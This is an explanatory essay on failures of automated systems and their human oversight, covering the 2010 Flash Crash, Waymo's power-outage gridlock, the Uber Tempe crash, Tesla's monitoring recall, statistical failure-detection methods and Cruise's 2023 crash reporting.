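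Khandani and Lo's follow-up paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), found further support in records of individual trades. If funds were closing positions that their models had chosen, trading should have been unusually heavy in the shares that common models rank highest or lowest, and it was. In early August, five common ranking measures explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between shares, compared with less than 5% throughout the first half of the year.

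The same trade records suggest two bursts of selling, one on the morning of 1 August and one on the morning of 6 August. A simulated strategy that traded every few minutes also lost money in the second week of August but made money before and after. Khandani and Lo take this as a sign that the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had withdrawn money from the market from 8 August. In 2007 they wrote that some industry insiders already knew what had happened, but by the time of the follow-up they thought that even the people involved might not have known everything that happened.

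### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

A loop similar to the one that built up the August losses over days can run in minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. The staff published a fuller joint report that September.

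Bad economic news from Europe had already made investors nervous, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 pm a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index) worth more than $4 billion. According to the joint report, as summarised in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program set its orders at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute and took no account of price or time.

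High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, were among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts and sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. They also traded the same contracts rapidly among themselves, which economists have called a "hot potato" effect. This raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. The selling program used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, so it sold faster.

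The effect can be large. Suppose other trading comes to *V* contracts a minute, the program sells a share *s* of the total, and traders resell each of its contracts *h* times. Its sales per minute then settle at

S = sV / (1 − s(1 + h)).

With *s* at 9% and no resale, the program sells about 0.1*V* contracts a minute. It sells twice as fast if traders resell each contract five times, and nine times as fast if they resell each one nine times. Above about ten resales, the rate never settles and the program keeps speeding up.

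By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. *The Flash Crash*, a later journal article, quotes the joint report's finding that buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained at 2:45:28, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This gave buyers time to place orders, and the price soon began to rise.

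The pause covered only the futures, and some individual shares continued to fall. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, recorded a trade in shares of the consulting firm Accenture at one cent, more than two minutes after the pause. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Accenture, but orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Regulators later extended automatic pauses to individual shares.

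### The dispute over the cause

The sale's speed and timing probably mattered more than its size. The whole order was about 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-mini contracts that CME Group reported to the SEC as traded that day. CME Group also maintained that its own markets had functioned properly. Kyle's *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* points out that the program sold unusually fast for an order of its size, and that earlier price falls had used up many of the buy orders.

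High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. Kyle argues that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented it. Their net holding peaked at less than 5% of the order. But he also finds that they slowed the fall at first and then made it worse, by selling what they had bought and by raising the trading volume to which the program responded.

Delayed prices may have added to the confusion. ForexLive (2010) reports that for more than five minutes, starting at 2:44 pm, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were at least 5 to 20 seconds late. The selling had begun 12 minutes earlier, so the delays cannot have started it. In 2015 US authorities charged a London-based trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and alleged that these orders contributed to the crash.

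Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*). That seems right. The program's rule was reasonable as long as high volume meant plenty of buyers, but on 6 May other programs produced high volume even though there were few buyers.

### San Francisco's power cut

Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so an event that affects a whole city can make many of them need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the resulting gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals.

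Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks remote assistance staff for confirmation before crossing. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Waymo as reporting a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The spike delayed replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

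Such a spike is hard to foresee from a record of ordinary days. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. On average ten need help at any moment, and more than 25 need it only about 0.002% of the time, so 25 staff would seem enough. If a power cut makes a fifth of the cars need help at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits about four minutes, even if no new requests arrive. But new requests are likely, because stopped cars block others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some Waymo cars were blocking other Waymo cars, and suggested that treating each car as independent could make such a jam hard to clear.

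Waymo said its approach had worked in smaller power outages (Awan, 2026, *Waymo's lessons from the San Francisco power outage*). Those outages probably involved too few cars at a time to overwhelm the staff. The figure of 7,000 crossings is no better evidence about the fleet, because it counts only successes, and a car can cross a junction safely after blocking it for several minutes.

City officials described more serious effects at a hearing in March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. That would be about half of the 3,067 vehicles that Waymo recalled nationwide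 that month, so the figure may count some cars more than once.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account partly supports him, since the cars could cross dark junctions but there were too few people to answer their requests for confirmation. But the software controlled when the cars sent those requests, so it helped create the shortage. As the power cut continued, Waymo had its cars pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

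Fewer requests should help in the next power cut, but another kind of emergency could cause a different surge. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed that weekend, and warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block roads after an earthquake or during a fire. More staff would not help cars that had lost their connection. At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how many remote staff it has for each car, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

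## How a good record weakens human supervision

Human supervision helps an automated system build a good record, but that record can then weaken the supervision. As the system improves, the people watching it get less practice and find it harder to pay attention. Their employer also gets less for their wages, and companies decide how many people should watch a system partly by how often it has needed help.

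Suppose a safety driver in a self-driving test car covers 200 miles a shift. The driver will intervene about once a week if the car needs help every 1,000 miles, but only about once every two years if it needs help every 100,000 miles. If each mile costs the company $1, it spends $1,000 per intervention in the first case and $100,000 in the second.

If the driver needs to intervene *f* times per mile and fails to in a share *m* of those cases, the accident rate is *f* × *m*. Say the software improves tenfold, from one needed intervention per 1,000 miles to one per 10,000. If *m* rises from 5% to 20%, the accident rate still falls by 60%. But if *m* rises to 60%, the accident rate rises by 20%.

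### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft (Bainbridge, 1983, *Ironies of Automation*). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over needs more skill than ordinary operation because the process is already behaving strangely, but operators' skills fade when they don't use them.

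An operator who has only been watching also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get that feel. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and whose successors would lack that experience.

Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. A manager trying to reduce costs would probably see the same record as a reason to cut the training budget.

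### Experiments on monitoring

Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She relied on Norman Mackworth's experiments, in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter after that. The decline is real, but "cannot" overstates it. However, the hand made 12 double jumps every half hour, far more often than a good automated system fails.

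In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how people monitor automation. Volunteers in a flight simulator did two tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. The volunteers caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when it kept switching between high and low. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch did well in both conditions, so complacency seems to depend on having other tasks to do at the same time.

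Driving studies have found similar effects. Reagan and colleagues (2021), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, lent cars to 20 drivers for a month. Among those whose car could help with steering, the odds of showing signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, more than doubled over the month.

Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, although they had received reminders and an explanation of the system's limits. The researchers' main explanation was that drivers expected the car to deal with the object, though some may have thought the bag was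 harmless.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
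|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg about 350 feet away and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and began to suppress braking | Looking down |
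| About 1 | Suppressing braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turned the steering wheel |

The software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road.

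Uber had added the one-second pause in braking because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake hard for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not use it to reduce the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

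The design therefore depended on an attentive operator. Bainbridge had warned that when a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do.

The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout. About 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

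Given the record, the operator had little reason to expect trouble. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. But those figures reflected the combined performance of the software and its operators. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, so someone or something had usually prevented a collision.

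Until autumn 2017, each of Uber's cars carried two operators. One watched the road and the other made notes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. If two people each miss 30% of hazards independently, both will miss only 9%. Two people who have both learned to trust the car will miss more than that, but a second operator would still have made it harder for the first to watch television while supervising the car.

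The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture led to three contributing factors: weak risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too little protection against automation complacency, which is paying too little attention to a system because it rarely fails. The other factors it cited were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

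The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That explanation is only partly convincing, because streaming a show for a whole trip is a deliberate choice, not a gradual loss of attention. But a good record makes such a choice seem less dangerous and makes others less likely to notice it. Uber had a camera facing the operator, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the footage of her before the crash.

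### Tesla's driver-monitoring recall

Uber's operator was a paid employee with three weeks of training, whereas Tesla relied on ordinary car owners to supervise Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver to watch the road. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla nevertheless disagreed with NHTSA's findings. The software update had five parts:

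- It made warnings larger and moved them higher on the screen in two models.
- It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on.
- It became stricter about attention near traffic lights and other controls off the highway.
- It suspended Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns for inattention.
- It offered a setting that made it clearer when Autopilot had stopped steering.

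Within five months, NHTSA was investigating whether the update worked. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), listed 20 crashes of updated cars. In nine of them, the car hit something or someone in its path. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began. The setting for steering was optional, and drivers could turn it off, even while driving.

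The letter gives no mileage, so the twenty crashes do not show that the update failed. Six of them involved slippery roads, where closer attention might not have helped. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison. By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure measures installation, not whether drivers pay more attention.

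### Tesla's robotaxis without monitors

Tesla's robotaxis originally carried a safety monitor in the front seat. The company began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, and by August its whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

A safety record from cars with human monitors cannot show how safe the cars are without them, because it leaves out the crashes the monitors prevented. To estimate that, Tesla would have to count the monitors' interventions and work out what would otherwise have happened.

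In July Tesla reported more than 380,000 miles without human monitors and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). But a newsletter critical of Tesla lists six crashes of driverless Teslas in May and June, based on reports to NHTSA (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). Both may be right, since companies have to report even trivial contacts.

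By the end of September, the total had reached 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles. Crashes rose from three in July to nine in August, an increase Motorhead emphasises, but Tesla's mileage was also growing quickly and passed a million by early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). A rough estimate from these totals is 18 crashes per million miles up to the end of July, 20 in August and 6 in September. These rates show no sign of steady deterioration, though the numbers are small.

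People still supervise these cars from a distance. Elon Musk told shareholders in December that Tesla staff drive stuck cars remotely, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Those operators faced the problem Bainbridge described, taking over at a difficult moment with little time to understand the situation.

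Tesla also plans to sell the public its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Musk said the software needed for this was unfinished (Levin, *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*).

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

A wrong answer from remote staff can undo a correct decision by the software. On 12 January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a school bus and requested help, but the wrong answer from remote staff overrode its decision to stop. The previous autumn's failure was different because it came from a defect in the software.

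According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed in the other direction. After the agent mistakenly answered "No", the Waymo car drove on, the driver behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

It is unclear whether complacency contributed. The NTSB's preliminary account, from March 2026, does not explain the agent's mistake or describe what the agent could see. The investigation was still open then, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. The agent may have had a poor view or too little time. Remote staff can also receive too many requests at once, as happened during San Francisco's power cut.

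One possible safeguard is to let agents make a car more cautious around school buses but not less. The car in Austin would then have waited until the stop arms folded. But a car that mistook some other vehicle for a school bus could block traffic until somebody came to move it.

### What reduces the problem

Regular practice can help. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or time on a simulator if that was impractical. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people caught more of an automatic system's failures after taking over its task for ten minutes.

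Training alone did not prevent the Tempe crash. The operator's course had included dummies that imitated pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. This practice helps an operator who sees the hazard, but she was looking at her phone.

Monitoring operators' attention deals with that problem more directly. In 11 months, Uber's infrequent video checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so regular checks would probably have caught more. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also brought back the second operator and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. The NTSB judged that the camera and the second operator began to address the failures in oversight. There is little evidence of their effect on crashes, because Uber had restricted testing to a one-mile loop at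 25 mph. In Victor and colleagues' experiment, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

Better automatic braking would have made the Tempe operator's attention less important. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, its revised software also avoided the crash, by braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Both companies had an interest in a good result, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

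Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is the strongest evidence for removing the driver. With nobody at the wheel, its cars do not depend on a bored person reacting within a second or two. But removing the driver works only if the software can handle emergencies by itself. Uber's could not, so removing the remaining operator would have made its cars more dangerous.

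## How operators detect failures after release

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to report its mistakes, so its operator has to find them in the car's data or hear about them from other people. Both take time, and the system usually keeps running in the meantime. If a new fault causes two failures a day and the operator takes three weeks to notice it, it will have caused about 42 failures by then.

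### From a log entry to a decision

An operator can find failures only in data it has kept. Salako and Muhammad describe a detailed log for a car's safety monitor, with a separate entry for each decision that records the software version, the data the monitor received and labels for conditions such as road type and weather. Logging every decision may be impractical, but there are precedents. In a large American field trial of vehicle safety applications, researchers recorded data ten times a second along with video, and analysts later reviewed the recordings.

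Analysts also need the ground truth for each entry. When the monitor allows a movement, they can often find it from what happened next. In an invented example from the paper, a car is 21 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second, less than three seconds from a collision. The monitor allows the planned movement, but analysts can tell from the later data that the monitor should have intervened.

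The operator then counts the failures and sends staff an alarm if the count crosses a limit. An alarm is useful only if staff read it and somebody has the authority to act. Knight's staff did not act on the 97 emails about its router. Waymo found the first known school bus event through its own monitoring, but did not decide to send out a fix until 38 days later, according to its recall report to NHTSA.

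### How many trips it takes to notice a doubled failure rate

Suppose a taxi service has averaged one failure per 100,000 trips, and an update raises this to two. Failures happen at random, so operators would learn little from a single batch of 100,000 trips. Even at the old rate, about a quarter of such batches would contain two or more failures.

In 910,000 trips, the operator should expect 9.1 failures at the old rate and 18.2 at the new one. If it raises an alarm at 15 or more failures, it has a 4.5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the doubling. About 910,000 trips is the minimum needed to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% and still have an 80% chance of catching the doubling, assuming the operator knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from an equally long earlier period, it needs about 1.9 million trips in each period.

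Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so it could accumulate 910,000 trips in less than two weeks. A service with 10,000 trips a week would need 91 weeks to do the same, and would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

Nobody knows in advance when a failure rate will change, so operators need a test they can run continuously. A control chart plots the count for each period against a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations above the average. For independent random failures, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. At 500,000 trips a week, the old rate produces an average of five failures a week, so the limit is 5 + 3√5, or 11.7. At that rate, a week with 12 or more failures would happen by chance about once in 180 weeks. After the rate doubles, each week has a 30% chance of reaching 12, so an alarm takes a little over three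 weeks on average.

This chart treats every week separately. Four weeks in a row with ten failures each would not raise an alarm, although together they would be strong evidence that the rate had risen. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead. After each batch of *n* trips with *x* failures, the operator updates a running total *S*:

S_new = max(0, S_old + x − kn), where k = (r₁ − r₀) / ln(r₁/r₀).

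Here *r*₀ is the normal failure rate and *r*₁ is the rate the operator wants to detect. A batch with exactly *k* failures per trip would be equally probable under either rate. In the taxi example, *k* is 1.44 per 100,000 trips, so each failure adds 1 to the total and every 100,000 trips subtract 1.44. At *r*₀ the total keeps falling back to zero, and at *r*₁ it climbs by about 0.56 per 100,000 trips. The operator raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level *h*.

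The table gives the average waits if the operator updates the total continuously and the total is at zero when the rate doubles.

| Alarm level *h* | Trips between false alarms | Trips needed to detect the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.3 million | 530,000 |
| 6 | 25 million | 880,000 |
| 8 | 103 million | 1.2 million |

At 500,000 trips a week, setting *h* to 6 gives about one false alarm a year and a delay of just under two weeks. Each step up in *h* roughly doubles the time between false alarms but adds only about 180,000 trips to the delay. With *h* at 8, false alarms are slightly rarer than on the control chart, and the average delay is about two and a half weeks instead of more than three.

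Operators watch many failure rates at once. If a company tracks 100 types of failure and the test for each type gives one false alarm a year, its staff will get about two false alarms a week. Combining the types into one total would reduce the false alarms, but the total might hardly change when one rare type of failure became much more common.

### When the right answer comes late or never

These tests require the operator to know which trips failed. A bank may not find out for years whether a borrower will repay, and a search company may never learn that somebody believed a wrong answer. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites the property company Zillow as an example of the damage a deteriorating model can do in this situation.

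Even a short delay in learning the true outcomes can leave many cases unchecked. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier that handles 300 cases a day under steadily changing conditions. If the true outcomes arrive a week late, the classifier handles another 2,100 cases before anyone can check the first.

Operators therefore look for signals that don't need ground truth. One common approach is to compare the system's current inputs with the old ones. Banks often divide applicants into bands, for example by income, and calculate a population stability index:

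PSI = (q₁ − p₁) ln(q₁/p₁) + … + (qₘ − pₘ) ln(qₘ/pₘ),

where *p*ᵢ is the old share of applicants in band *i* and *q*ᵢ is the new share. If three bands go from 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants to 30%, 40% and 30%, the index is 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.1 deserves a look and anything above 0.25 is serious.

Operators can also watch the model's confidence. If a model is right in 90% of the cases where it is 90% sure, and the same holds at every other confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy. A fall in confidence then suggests a fall in accuracy. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) trains a second model on the original model's most confident new predictions, treating them as correct, and uses it to help decide whether the original needs retraining. But if those predictions are wrong, the second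 model will learn the same mistakes.

A third option is to have people check a sample of cases, which is the most reliable method for common errors. To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, reviewers would have to check about 1,800 randomly chosen cases. Rare failures are much harder to find this way, since a random sample of 10,000 trips has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 100,000 trips. Reviewers can concentrate on suspicious trips, such as those with hard braking, but they will then miss failures that look like ordinary driving.

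In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) present a method that estimates how a model's accuracy changes as conditions shift gradually, and triggers a check against ground truth when the estimate becomes too uncertain. It outperformed existing methods in several tests with gradual shifts, but it is not designed for sudden changes, such as a new software release.

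### How well these signals predict real errors

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, notes that detected shifts in a model's inputs do not always affect its performance. Checking more inputs also makes false alarms more likely. If an operator checks 22 inputs and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, each round of checks has a 68% chance of producing at least one, assuming the checks are independent.

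*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* found this problem in a test of a model with 22 inputs. Alerts appeared before the researchers had introduced any drift, and later alerts did not track the size of the drift. Another monitor, which checked whether the inputs kept their usual relationships to one another, never raised an alarm, even though the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 78% to below 70%. Those monitors would have been little help to operators, although other thresholds might have given better results and the paper promotes testing before release as an alternative.

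A harmful change can also leave all of a system's inputs unchanged. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated a bank's credit decisions. In one scenario, the researchers changed applicants' incomes, debts and use of credit. In another, they made the same changes and also reversed between 2% and 20% of the records of who defaulted. The monitors' readings were identical in both scenarios in all ten periods. When the researchers changed only the default records, the readings did not change.

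The researchers expected this, because the monitors used only the inputs and the model's predictions. Adjusting such a monitor cannot fix the problem, so the operator still needs some fresh ground truth. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* proposes monitoring how much each input contributes to the predictions. This could reduce false alarms about inputs that the model hardly uses, but it has the same limitation.

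Some newer methods come with mathematical guarantees, but only under assumptions. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) estimates a model's error on radio signals, and the estimate is right on average if engineers have measured the noise correctly. The monitored error can still differ from the error in use. Operators mainly need the estimate to rank models in the right order, which the theory does not guarantee, so the paper tests this by experiment. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan (2025) adapted statistical process control, which includes control charts, to work without ground truth. He reports promising results, but from simulations.

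### What outsiders notice

Internal monitoring covers every vehicle, but it often relies on the same software that made the mistake. A car that does not recognise a lane closure cannot log that it has entered one. Outside observers, such as police officers and school bus cameras, can detect these errors because they do not depend on the car's software, but they see only a small part of what a fleet does.

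Comparing the two sources can help estimate how many violations are missing from both. Suppose a company's logs contain 30 school bus violations, the cameras recorded 20, and 12 appear in both. The logs include 12 of the cameras' 20, or 60%. If they include 60% of all violations, the true total is about 30 / 0.6 = 50. The two sources together contain 38, so about 12 are missing from both. The number missing is probably higher, because violations that are hard to detect with one source may also be hard to detect with the other.

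Outsiders also notice harm that a company might not count as a failure. TTNews (2026) reported that in July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, called on developers to fix problems that had led their cars to interfere with emergency crews. If a car stops safely in front of a fire engine, a log of collisions may show no problem.

### What US crash reports cover

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. The order applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash.

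| Type of crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Vehicle towed away (automated driving systems only) | Five days |
| Other property damage likely to exceed $1,000 (automated driving systems only) | 15th of the following month |
| Less damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |

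Companies that fail to report fully and truthfully face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Under this order, a crash requires a physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. A car can count as involved without touching anything if it contributed to someone else's collision. But companies do not have to report a car that passes a stopped school bus, enters a closed lane or blocks an ambulance if nobody hits anything. Their separate duty to report safety defects begins only once they have identified one.

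Some people who commented on NHTSA's reporting order this year wanted it to require more. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to require reports of total mileage, which it says it can request during an investigation. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and also relies on complaints and media reports. This approach may be enough to find defects that cause crashes, but it leaves the discovery of other failures partly to chance. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

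The reporting duty starts when a company learns of a crash, so a company with poor data connections to its cars may report fewer crashes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examined two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise assistance system hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. Ford's data programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* says that Ford learned of one crash from social media two weeks later, and of the other from NTSB investigators a month later.

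Ford reported 35 incidents between July 2021 and December 2025, according to the NTSB. Drivers or their representatives were the source for 16. Ford listed the cars' own data as the source for only two, and the driver had also told the company about one of those. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses some crashes involving driver assistance, and recommended that NHTSA require new cars with such systems to report crashes to their makers automatically. The database probably misses a smaller share of driverless taxi crashes, because the operators own the cars and collect far more data from them.

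### Cruise and the crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise had plenty of data about its worst crash, and within hours more than 100 employees knew what had happened. The main account is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's regulator of paid rides.

At about 9:29 pm, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. She had entered the crosswalk against the signal and paused in the Nissan's lane. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her and then stopped. The Nissan's driver fled.

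The Cruise car then tried to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after some collisions. Cruise explained in a blog post that the car had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. The software could have moved it as far as 100 feet, but one wheel was spinning against her leg, and the software detected the difference in wheel speeds, treated it as a sensor fault and stopped the car.

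The collision was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, five million miles without such an injury are compatible with a rate as high as one every 1.7 million miles. Cruise later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so its early record could easily have contained no sign of the fault.

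The evidence of the dragging reached Cruise's staff slowly. The car soon sent a 14-second video, but it ended before the dragging. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, but was told to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures to the usual channel. A 45-second video that included the dragging was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system did not notify staff until 6:28 am, after it had processed all the other data from the car. An engineering director had already worked out from other data that the car had moved again, and told colleagues at 3:45 am.

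Cruise's leaders were busy correcting early news stories that blamed their car for the first impact. Their press statement, issued at 12:53 am, did not mention the dragging, which they did not yet know about. They left the statement unchanged after they found out. That afternoon, safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road, and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it.

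On 3 October Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California DMV. Its staff planned to let the full video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging aloud. Internet problems probably prevented officials in those three meetings from seeing all of the video clearly. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw it clearly later that day and asked about the dragging. NHTSA received a copy of the video that afternoon, but Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left the dragging out. Nobody had told the paralegal who filed the second report to include it. Stanford CIS noted that the report due after 30 days did include it.

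The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere. In November the company recalled the software on 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash, and Vogt resigned.

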